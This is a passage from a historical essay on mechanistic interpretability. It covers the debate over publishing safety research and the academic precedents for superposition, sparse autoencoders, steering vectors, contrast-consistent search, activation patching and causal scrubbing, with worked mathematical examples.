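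H3 shows that interpretability can inspire capabilities research, but not that the effect is large. One commenter replied that, as far as he knew in 2023, no design inspired by interpretability had contributed to the best models or kept its advantage as models grew. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most progress in capabilities had come from broad ideas and trial and error, with little help from detailed knowledge of networks. A critic of open publication answered that interpretability had done just as little for alignment by then, so its poor record could not show whether capabilities or alignment would gain more from it.

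Both sides also cited the fact that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. Supporters of publishing argued that interpretability therefore had the most to gain from new recruits, and that one more idea would make little difference to the larger field. Opponents argued that the same imbalance meant capabilities researchers would be the first to exploit whatever was published. The disagreement depends on which field is short of ideas. If capabilities researchers already have many ways to improve their models, another would help them little, but a single workable method could greatly help people trying to make models safe.

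Other replies concerned the harm secrecy could do. Nanda wanted a large field that included academics, and thought barriers to sharing would damage it. He and Casper both said that researchers should usually choose a different project if theirs would be too harmful to publish. Another commenter compared interpretability to software libraries, which improve because thousands of users complain about them and make small corrections. On that view, secrecy does more harm than it would if progress depended on one brilliant insight.

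The more cautious respondents were concerned about future work. One contributor thought that current work was safe to publish because it explained so little. He expected alignment to require enough understanding to write a language model as good as GPT-2 by hand, and thought that people who understood that much could probably build much more powerful systems. Nate Soares, a prominent alignment researcher, would have preferred a large community that shared its results only among its members and promised not to use them for capabilities.

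Many academics would find this worry strange. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, answers doubts about the usefulness of interpretability by calling for methods with "a clear path from analysis to improvement". It cites as successes studies of attention that led to better models, though Hobbhahn and Chan would have counted them as possibly harmful.

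The argument was a weak reason to withhold the results that existed in 2023, and even some people who took it seriously thought so. It still holds as a warning about much better interpretability, because nobody has shown that this would help only safety. How far the argument kept the two communities apart is hard to tell, since nobody can count the results that people chose not to publish. But none of the three answers on Krueger's list is about danger, which suggests that habit and convenience mattered more.

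### Laboratory publishing and outside review

Leading laboratories now publish both in journals and directly online. Staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. OpenAI has followed Anthropic in starting a blog for alignment research, and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced its move towards practical tasks in an online post.

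Companies have their own reasons to withhold results. Ford reports that from about 2022, as DeepMind and OpenAI turned their research into products, they restricted what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read drafts for unflattering implications. He said that most of their comments were about appearances, and that the prospect of refusal affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about the benefits of AI were held to a much lower standard than claims about its harms. This testimony is anonymous, comes from one company and is about research in general. If it also holds for interpretability, outsiders will see a selection of results that favours the company, and peer review cannot correct this because the withheld papers are never submitted.

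Ford argues more broadly that AI safety research lacks outside scrutiny. A small group of people who share funders, offices and friends can mistake their agreement for evidence. Several readers of Transformer thought this description was out of date. One said that most MATS scholars now publish at a main conference, and another listed the government institutes, companies, charities and universities that now work on AI safety. Neither gave figures. If the claim about MATS is right, new safety researchers get more outside review than their predecessors did in 2022, but this would not change the company vetting that Ford describes.

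Conference review has not been enough to settle disputes either. Lan and colleagues cite two peer-reviewed studies of how small networks learn the operations of mathematical groups, such as addition on a clock face. The studies reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. A third paper later found that each was partly right, and that their results could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

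Lan and colleagues therefore propose *continuous reviewing*, in which researchers go on checking a result after publication. They describe the idea as something like LessWrong with extra functions, and it has three parts:

- A shared platform would collect replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results that do not fit in a paper, and authors could revise their claims at any time.
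- Users would turn the checks that prove useful into guidelines, such as running a method on a random network to make sure that it finds nothing there.
- Software would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If one of them turned out to be false, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it.

In the screening example, another researcher might show that the supposed circuit for employment gaps responds to any mention of a date. On a forum, that finding could end up in a comment that few people read. Under this proposal, it would stay attached to the original claim and to every later claim that relied on it.

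The plan would combine the speed of a forum with the lasting record of a journal, but Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it still lacks the active users it needs. Checking other people's work takes time and brings little prestige, and researchers with a deadline would rather write a new paper. To encourage this work, the plan would give reviewers public profiles and credit for small contributions, as GitHub does for programmers. That will help only if employers and funders come to value these profiles and credits. Second Look Research, a separate effort that Lan and colleagues mention, aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and other safety research in one place, so it doesn't depend on attracting many volunteers.

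## Were superposition, sparse features and steering directions new?

When safety researchers began publishing at academic conferences in 2023, NLP researchers complained that some of the work was not new. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, welcomed Zou and colleagues' paper on representation engineering as important but said it failed "to engage with a large body of work on these topics" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, who collected such complaints, the missing work included direct precedents and improved baselines.

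Others were less polite about apparent rediscoveries. Jacob Andreas wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi thought an ability reported in language models was probably not new and recalled an example from a 2014 paper, though he granted that current models probably did it much better. In 2024 Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch the mechanistic interpretability community "rediscover manifolds with non-trivial topologies", meaning shapes such as rings.

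"Not new" can mean that earlier researchers had the same idea, used the same method or made the same finding. The difference matters for credit, because researchers can make a new finding with an old method, or be the first to demonstrate an old idea.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the representation of more features than a network has dimensions. Suppose the screening model had only two numbers in which to record three properties of an application: a long gap in employment, management experience and a professional licence. It could give two of the properties a number each and ignore the third. Or it could give each property a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

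$$W_1=(1,\,0),\qquad W_2=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad W_3=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Each of these vectors has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. The model stores an application as $h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + x_3W_3$, where $x_i$ is 1 if the application has property $i$ and 0 if not. To read property $i$ back, it computes $W_i^\top h$ and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

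| Properties present | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Gap and management | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two readings of −0.5 in the first row are *interference*, because the gap has changed the readings for properties that the applicant doesn't have. The ReLU removes this interference, and the model recovers the application exactly. If two properties are present, the model recovers each at half strength. If all three are present, their vectors cancel out, and the application looks as if it had none of them.

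How much this matters depends on how often the properties occur together. If each occurs independently in 1% of applications, only about 1% of the applications with at least one property have more than one. If each occurs in half, 57% do. Superposition works well when features are *sparse*, meaning each is rarely present.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress artificial features and recover them. In one experiment, a network had only two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were common, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

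They also explained why the ReLU is essential. For a network without one, the error behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference. If all three features in the example have an importance of 1, the triangle costs $6 \times 0.25 = 1.5$. Storing two features at right angles and dropping the third costs only 1, so that is the better choice. With a ReLU, and only one feature present at a time, the negative interference costs nothing. The triangle then costs 0, while dropping a feature still costs 1.

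### Older versions of the idea

Elhage and colleagues wrote that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea", and related ideas go back decades. Barez and colleagues' history of the subject starts well before modern deep learning and includes Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 demonstration that networks can learn *distributed representations*, in which several neurons together represent a concept. Hinton's network represented 24 members of two families with six neurons, which learned properties such as nationality and generation. Six neurons were enough because the family members shared these properties, which is different from storing 24 independent features in six dimensions.

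The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe discussed distributed codes in 1989, and Elhage and colleagues use an example of his to separate two meanings of the term. Suppose neurons that are either on or off have to represent 16 items, four shapes in each of four colours. A local code uses 16 neurons, one for each item. One kind of distributed code uses four neurons for shape and four for colour. Another numbers the items in binary and needs only four neurons, since $2^4 = 16$. The binary code is like superposition because it represents more items than there are neurons. It also fails when items appear together. If 0001 and 0010 are both active, the result is 0011, the code for a third item.

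Elhage and colleagues thought that the chance of features occurring together was more central to their work than to the neuroscience they had read. Mathematicians had studied a similar problem under the name *compressed sensing*. They knew that recovering a list of $n$ numbers with only $k$ nonzero entries requires a number of measurements roughly proportional to $k\log(n/k)$, which can be much smaller than $n$.

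Stephen Casper, who had accused the safety community of insularity, argued in 2023 that machine learning already had a word, "entangled", for the problem that the new terms "polysemanticity" and "superposition" described. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had called representations entangled if they mixed the separate factors behind the data, such as an object's lighting and rotation. Many researchers then tried to train models in which each dimension stood for one factor. Casper thought the new terms had helped to divide people working on the same problem.

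He was largely right about polysemanticity, which is one neuron responding to unrelated things. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though two dimensions are enough to hold them. Rotating the axes separates these features, but when three features share a plane, as in superposition, no rotation can give each its own axis. Disentanglement research also tended to assume that a few important factors explain the data, whereas superposition matters most when there are a great many features, each rare and unimportant on its own. Casper acknowledged that the 2022 paper discussed related work much more thoroughly than the group's earlier articles.

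The closest precedent came from NLP. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The word "tie" has a single vector but can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of tying. They found that

$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \cdots,$$

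where the vectors on the right are those the separate senses would have had if someone had labelled every occurrence. They called this "linear superposition". In their mathematical model of text, each weight $\alpha_i$ is the share of occurrences that have that sense.

To test this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial words with two senses and compared the resulting vectors with the predicted ones. When they merged ten pairs, the average cosine similarity was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. It stayed above 0.7 when artificial words replaced about 90% of the vocabulary. They then searched the 300-dimensional space for about 2,000 directions, using at most five to represent each word. For "tie", the search found directions close to words about clothing, sports results and electrical cables, but also one close to words for opera singers. The last one or two directions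 for a word were often mistakes like this.

Six years before "Toy Models of Superposition", Arora and colleagues described word vectors using 2,000 directions in 300 dimensions. They also used the word "superposition", but explained it differently. A word has the same vector in every sentence, so the vector blends all the contexts in which the word appears and always contains every sense of the word. In the toy networks, different inputs contain different features, and the network can tolerate interference between features because they seldom occur together.

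Elhage and colleagues claimed the first unambiguous demonstration of feature superposition in neural networks. They had created the features, so they knew which ones the network should contain. They also worked out when superposition occurs, and found that a network switches sharply between ignoring a feature, making it share space and giving it its own dimension. Another of their networks used 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which showed that networks can calculate with features in superposition as well as store them. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry of the features was partly a peculiarity of the toy models, and said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

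In the original version of their paper, Elhage and colleagues attributed the superposition hypothesis to two earlier papers from their own group. In a revised web version, they added that assuming something like superposition had already helped researchers find interpretable structure, and they wrote a new section on sparse coding.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

*Sparse coding* is the method that Arora and colleagues used to find their 2,000 directions. Given a collection of vectors $h$, it looks for a dictionary of directions $\phi_i$, and coefficients $\alpha_i(h)$ for each vector, that minimise

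$$\sum_h\left(\Big\|h-\sum_i \alpha_i(h)\,\phi_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|\alpha_i(h)|\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the coefficients to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. (Arora and colleagues set a limit of five non-zero coefficients instead of using a penalty.) A standard sparse autoencoder minimises the same expression, with one added condition:

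$$\alpha_i(h)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top h+b_i).$$

Sparse coding searches for the best coefficients separately for every $h$. An SAE learns weights $w_i$ and biases $b_i$, then uses them to compute the coefficients for any $h$ in a single step. This is much faster, but the reconstruction may be worse because that step may not produce the best coefficients.

The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field made sparse coding famous in 1996. They applied it to photographs of natural scenes and obtained small, oriented edges, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors in 2015, and Arora and colleagues did so in 2016. In 2018 Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which they called SPINE, for the same purpose. Yun and colleagues extended the approach to a transformer's activations in 2021,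 and the SAEs of 2023 followed.

| Work | What the researchers decomposed | Method | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Natural images | Sparse coding | To explain cells in the visual cortex |
| Faruqui and colleagues, 2015 | Word vectors | Sparse coding | To improve the vectors for NLP tasks |
| Arora and colleagues, 2016 | Word vectors | Sparse coding | To find the senses of words |
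| SPINE, 2018 | Word vectors | Sparse autoencoder | To make the vectors interpretable |
| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | Activations of BERT, a language model | Sparse coding | To see what each layer represents |
| Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Activations of small language models | Sparse autoencoder | To find units for analysing circuits |

By 2021, researchers outside the safety community had the idea, the mathematics and the autoencoder, and had applied sparse coding to a transformer's activations. Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, described those activations in their title as a "linear superposition". Barez and colleagues say that SAEs build directly on decades of such work, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in 2023 that they had drawn significantly on it.

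The scale of the work changed most. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues warned that sparse coding for a truly large language model might involve millions of neurons and billions of pieces of text, which they called a major engineering challenge. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge then tried a sparse autoencoder on artificial data and recovered the true features almost perfectly, but their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. In 2023 Anthropic researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. A year later, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

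Interpretability researchers also used sparse coding differently and for a new purpose. Olshausen and Field had treated the brain's neurons as the sparse code for an image, whereas interpretability researchers treat a network's neurons as a signal that mixes many features and look for a sparse code behind it. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of features would support claims about safety, for example that no feature connected with deception plays a part in certain circuits. Nobody had expected word vectors to support such claims.

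### Word arithmetic and steering vectors

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vectors of related words differ in regular ways, so that

$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}} \approx v_{\text{queen}}.$$

Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives a rough direction for gender. A *steering vector* uses the same kind of subtraction inside a running language model. For instance, Turner and colleagues (2023) recorded a model's activations for the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one from the other, and added the difference while the model was writing something else:

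$$h' = h + c\,\big(h_{\text{Love}} - h_{\text{Hate}}\big),$$

where $c$ sets the strength. The text became more affectionate.

Word-vector arithmetic and steering vectors both rely on the idea that a difference between two vectors captures a concept, and Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors to the earlier work on word vectors. The findings differ, because the arithmetic that gives "queen" shows how the vectors are arranged, while steering intervenes on a running network. Critics also soon noticed that many interesting properties of word vectors had little to do with how well models performed when they used them.

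NLP researchers had taken that step too. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, then used it to adjust the activations of an older type of language model, which made the model better at choosing between singular and plural verbs. The term "steering vector" comes from a 2022 NLP conference paper by Subramani and colleagues. For each sentence they wanted a model to produce, they computed a separate vector through repeated adjustment. Turner and colleagues' method was simpler because it needed only a pair of contrasting prompts and no training.

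Zou and colleagues also collected activations from contrasting prompts and used the resulting directions to detect and control concepts such as honesty. Belinkov had good reason to object to the missing citations, given the earlier work by NLP researchers. But that work doesn't show that anyone had already found a direction for honesty in a modern chat model.

Research on the board game Othello produced a clearly new finding. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues had trained a transformer to predict legal moves, and a non-linear probe could read the board state from its activations but linear probes could not. This seemed to count against the idea that networks represent features as directions. Chris Olah suggested that the model might be using different features from those the researchers had looked for. In a comment published with the revised paper by Elhage and colleagues, Nanda describes how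 he found them. The model plays both sides, so it records whether a piece is "mine" or "my opponent's" rather than black or white. A linear probe could read these features easily. When Nanda changed the represented board by pushing the activations along the probe's directions, the model made moves that were legal on the new board.

### Contrast-consistent search

Andreas's joke about probing fits *contrast-consistent search* (CCS) well. Burns and colleagues introduced CCS in 2022 as a way to find out what a language model treats as true without telling the probe which statements are true. They turned each question into two opposite statements, such as "The applicant has a degree" ($x^+$) and "The applicant does not have a degree" ($x^-$). A probe reads the activations for each statement and gives a probability $p$ that it is true. Training minimises

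$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Casper objected that the paper barely discussed the literature on probes, even though its method is a probe and others had already trained probes without labels. He also thought "unsupervised" was the wrong word, because somebody has to construct the opposite statements, and would have called the method "contrastive probing".

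That name would have made the connection clearer and warned readers about a familiar weakness of probes. The formula doesn't refer to truth, so the probe could learn some other property that one statement in each pair has and the other lacks. Burns and colleagues removed the most obvious candidate, the difference in wording between the positive and negative statements. CCS added the training objective and a reason for wanting it, which is that a probe trained on human labels is of little use for questions that humans can't answer.

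### The logit lens and induction heads

Ideas also travelled in the other direction. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the *logit lens* in a post on LessWrong. A language model multiplies the activations of its last layer, $h_L$, by a matrix $U$ to get a score, or logit, for every possible next word. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations of an earlier layer, $h_\ell$, so that $Uh_\ell$ shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. In practice, researchers first rescale the activations as the last layer does. If the text ends with "six years of management", researchers can see at which layer "experience" becomes the most likely next word.

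Before the logit lens, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a separate probe on each layer of image classifiers to follow how the classifiers' predictions developed. The logit lens required no training because it reused the model's output matrix. A later version, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. Geva and colleagues used the logit lens approach in 2022 to interpret parts of transformers, and Chuang and colleagues compared the predictions of different layers in 2024 to make a model's answers more factual. The logit lens also drew the standard criticism of probes, that it gives a very incomplete causal explanation.

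Induction heads also had precedents in NLP, including heads that attend to the previous word, but the account of how two heads work together was new. In the ABABA example, the first head records at each position which word came before it. At the last A, the second head attends to a position recorded as "preceded by A", which contains a B. A list of what each head attends to would not show that the second head depends on the first head's output.

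Olsson and colleagues (2022) also found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, just as the model becomes much better at using earlier text to predict what comes next. Saphra and others in NLP had been studying how language models change during training since 2019, but they had not connected such a sudden improvement to induction heads. The evidence was strongest in small models, where the researchers could remove the heads or change the model's design and see the effect. In large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the improvement.

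## Were activation patching and causal scrubbing new?

NLP researchers published activation patching in 2020, two years before the ROME paper, which Neel Nanda's 2022 guide credited with the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one about gender bias and the other about logical inference. Causal scrubbing, which safety researchers introduced in 2022, also has academic precedents, though they resemble it less closely.

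### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal mediation analysis* is a statistical method for working out how a cause produces its effect. In the standard example, a drug gives patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects their disease. The aspirin is the *mediator*. The part of the drug's effect that goes through the aspirin is the *indirect effect*, and the rest is the *direct effect*. In a clinical trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A neural network is easier to study, because researchers can run the same sentence through it repeatedly and set any component to any value.

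Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated the neurons and attention heads of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, as mediators. They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}.$$

A value below 1 fits the stereotype that nurses are women. To find out how much a neuron contributes to it, they changed "nurse" to "man" and took the following steps:

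1. Run the model on the nurse prompt, and record $y$ and the neuron's activation $z$.
2. Run it on the man prompt and record both again. The proportional change in $y$ is the total effect.
3. Run the nurse prompt again, but set the neuron to its value from the man prompt. The change in $y$ is now the indirect effect.
4. Run the man prompt again, but hold the neuron at its value from the nurse prompt. This gives the direct effect.

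The formula for the indirect effect on one prompt is

$$\text{IE} = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z(\text{man})}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1.$$

The probabilities in this table are invented to show the calculation:

| Prompt | Source of the neuron's value | p(he) | p(she) | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Nurse | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | None (baseline) |
| Man | Man | 60% | 10% | 6 | Total: 23 |
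| Nurse | Man | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | Indirect: 1 |
| Man | Nurse | 55% | 10% | 5.5 | Direct: 21 |

Swapping this one neuron doubles the ratio, but most of the total effect passes through other parts of the network. The direct and indirect effects add up to 22 instead of 23 because a neuron's influence can depend on activity in the rest of the network. In the real example, $y$ was about 0.14 for the nurse and 13.1 for the man, which gives a total effect of roughly 93.

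Vig and colleagues also tested attention heads, using sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. In the small version of GPT-2, swapping just 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as swapping them all. For neurons, however, testing one at a time would have badly underestimated their combined effect. The indirect effects of swapping them individually added up to 4.0, but swapping them all together gave 112.3.

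### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) used swaps to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The network's task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "dance" implies "move", but "not move" implies "not dance". A simple algorithm can solve such examples by finding the relation between the two words and reversing it if the sentences contain "not".

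To test whether the language model BERT worked this way, they copied an internal vector from one example into the same place in another, which they called an *interchange intervention*. If the vector stores the relation between the words, BERT's answer should flip when the two examples have opposite relations and stay the same when they don't. They made about 7 million swaps at one location, covering every pair of their 2,678 examples. The algorithm's predictions held for every swap only within certain groups of examples, the largest with 98. Groups that large would almost never arise by chance, but 98 examples are a small part of the dataset. They had not searched every location or every possible group, and they described the method as "not yet formally grounded".

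A year later, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, provided the formal grounding. They used the example of a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Suppose someone thinks it first computes $S = x + y$, stores the result at a location $L$ and then adds $z$. For the input (1, 2, 3), $S$ is 3. For (4, 5, 6), it is 9. If we run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but set $S$ to 9, the answer is 9 + 3 = 12. The network should also answer 12 when we copy the activations at $L$ from the second run into the first. In general, for any inputs $a$ and $a'$,

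$$C^{\,S \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{\,L \leftarrow a'}(a),$$

where $C$ is the algorithm, $N$ is the network, and the arrow means that the value comes from the run on $a'$. With three digits there are 1,000 inputs, so a complete test of $L$ takes a million swaps.

The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if each of its variables corresponds to a separate set of the network's components, and intervening on the variables has the same results as the matching interventions on the components. This definition gives a precise criterion for when a short algorithm fairly describes a large network. In a test with more complicated sentences, a BERT-based model that answered 88% correctly partly matched the proposed algorithm, while an older type of network that answered only 46% correctly showed no sign of matching it.

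The method depends on a good guess about what to look for. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss a structure that is there. One way around this is to train the network to have the desired structure, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) aims to do.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used activation patching to find where a language model retrieves facts. This is the ROME paper, and it calls the technique *causal tracing*. It involves three runs:

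- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
- In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
- In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one activation to its clean value.

The indirect effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them.

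All three lines of work use the same central operation. Researchers save an activation from one run of the network, write it into the same place in a second run, and look at the output the later layers produce. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes causal tracing as essentially causal mediation analysis applied to a transformer's internal states.

The three methods differ in how they set up the two runs and what they measure. Vig and colleagues changed a word in the input and copied activations from that run into the original, to see whether the output changed. Meng and colleagues added noise and copied activations from the original run into the noisy one, to see whether the right answer came back. Geiger and colleagues compared the output after each swap with an algorithm's prediction, while the other two groups had no such prediction to check. Meng and colleagues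 also froze some modules while restoring others, to isolate particular paths through the network. Vig and colleagues had recommended studying specific paths as a next step.

Later circuit work often replaced activations instead of restoring them. To study how GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence, researchers kept a proposed circuit intact, set all activations outside it to average values and checked that the model still picked the right name.

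Meng and colleagues credited Vig and colleagues with showing that mediation analysis was a natural fit for this kind of problem, and did not claim to have invented the technique. Yonatan Belinkov is an author of both papers. The 2022 guide later misattributed the technique to ROME. The names probably made this mistake easier, since a search for "activation patching" would not have found a paper about mediation analysis or interchange interventions. Popular reading lists also started too late to include either. Vig and colleagues took the mathematics from Judea Pearl and other specialists in causality, and mentioned a 2019 paper that had applied mediation analysis to simpler models.

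### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues published on the AI Alignment Forum in 2022, was a response to the lack of a standard way to judge explanations of neural networks. Researchers were using whatever checks suited the case, and a reader had to understand both the network and the explanation to tell whether the checks were good enough. Causal scrubbing gives a whole explanation a single score. It works like this:

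1. State the hypothesis as a simple diagram of a computation, and say which part of the network carries out each step.
2. For each of those parts, replace its activation with one from another input for which that step has the same result.
3. For each part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, take the activation from an input chosen at random.
4. Make all the replacements together, working back from the output to the input, and measure how well the network still performs.

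For example, the toy screening model's score is $s = 61 - 20h_1 + 0h_2$, where $h_1$ records an employment gap and $h_2$ records gender. To test the hypothesis that only the gap matters, we would take the applicant who scored 41 and replace $h_1$ with the value from another applicant with a gap, and $h_2$ with the value from any applicant. The score would still be 41, so the hypothesis would pass. To test the hypothesis that only gender matters, we would keep $h_2$ the same and draw $h_1$ at random. Some women with gaps would then score 61, so the hypothesis would fail.

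The usual score is the share of performance that survives:

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of error, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after someone has shuffled the correct answers. If (to invent some numbers) the random loss is 1.0, the intact model's is 0.2 and the scrubbed model's is 0.4, the hypothesis recovers 75% of the performance.

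Redwood first tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The researchers thought they knew which three attention heads delivered the answer and what each one checked. When they added claims about how some of the heads got their information, the hypothesis recovered 88% or 84% of the model's performance, depending on which heads the claims covered, and 72% with all the claims together. They concluded that their account was roughly right but subtly wrong in several places.

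They also tested induction heads, the field's best-known circuit, in a two-layer model and found them more complicated than the usual description. A simple version of the standard account recovered only 35% of the performance on web text they had selected because induction was likely to help there. This rose to 86% when they let the head match three consecutive pieces of text instead of one and allowed information to flow along some extra paths.

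Causal abstraction already had much of this, including the simple model, the matching of its parts to parts of the network, and the use of activations from other inputs as a test. Redwood compared causal scrubbing with ROME's causal tracing and with several kinds of ablation, but not with interchange interventions. In 2023 a reader of Stephen Casper's criticism of the safety community noticed the similarity to Geiger's work and wondered whether this was another case of duplicated effort, though he said he had not looked closely.

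Causal scrubbing was new in making every permitted replacement at once, at every level of the network, and reducing the result to one number. The theory of causal abstraction soon covered such nested swaps too. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines recursive interchange interventions, in which the value written into one component comes from a run where other components' values have already been swapped.

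### What each test can refute

| Test | Source of the replacement | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation analysis | A run on an edited prompt | The output doesn't change, although the component was supposed to carry the effect |
| Causal tracing | The clean run, copied into a noisy one | The correct answer doesn't come back |
| Interchange intervention | A run on another example | The output differs from the algorithm's prediction |
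| Causal scrubbing | Many inputs that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable | The network performs worse |

Mediation analysis and causal tracing can show that a component matters, but not that an explanation is complete. When components work together, as the neurons in GPT-2 did, finding no effect from one of them is only weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Redwood also objected that the noise used in causal tracing pushes a network into states it would never normally reach, and may do nothing if the activations are much larger than the noise. Meng and colleagues had tried several kinds of noise and found that their results held. The two papers from 2020 avoided the noise problem by using activations from real sentences.

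An interchange intervention tests a more precise claim than causal scrubbing does, because the algorithm has to predict the output after every swap. Causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis only to decide which inputs are interchangeable. In the screening example, the false hypothesis that a gap *raises* the score by 20 points would allow exactly the same replacements as the truth, so scrubbing could not reject it, but an interchange intervention would. However, scrubbing tests all of an explanation's claims together, including the claim that nothing else matters, whereas researchers often use interchange interventions on one variable at a time.

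Neither test can separate two properties that always occur together in the data. If every applicant with a gap were a woman and every applicant without one were a man, a hypothesis about gender would do just as well as one about gaps. Redwood also warned that scrubbing may pass an explanation that omits something important. For example, some components of a network may apply a rule of thumb while others suppress it when it would be wrong. If researchers test only cases where the rule works, the suppressing components only hurt performance, and an explanation that ignores them looks better than it should. Passing any of these tests therefore gives an explanation only provisional support, and more than one explanation may pass.

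Causal scrubbing had less influence than its designers expected. Buck Shlegeris, one of them, later wrote that he still thought it was the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but that few people had built on it. His reasons were that the method was fairly annoying to implement, that it made people's explanations look bad, and that the field was not very interested in checking whether explanations were faithful. Another researcher replied that people had used it successfully on a number of toy models.

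### Two common frameworks

Since then, academics have tried to give the field a common theory. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents causal abstraction as the foundation for mechanistic interpretability. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) organises the field around mediation analysis instead. It sorts earlier work by the kind of component researchers treated as the mediator, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction in activation space, and by how they searched for it. It also discusses when each kind of mediator is most suitable.

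Belinkov, David Bau of the ROME paper and Samuel Marks of Anthropic helped write the survey, so it is partly a joint effort between the two communities. The preprint, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), has "causal interpretability" in its subtitle, while the published version has "mechanistic interpretability". Both versions criticize most studies for using ad hoc evaluations, as Redwood had in 2022.

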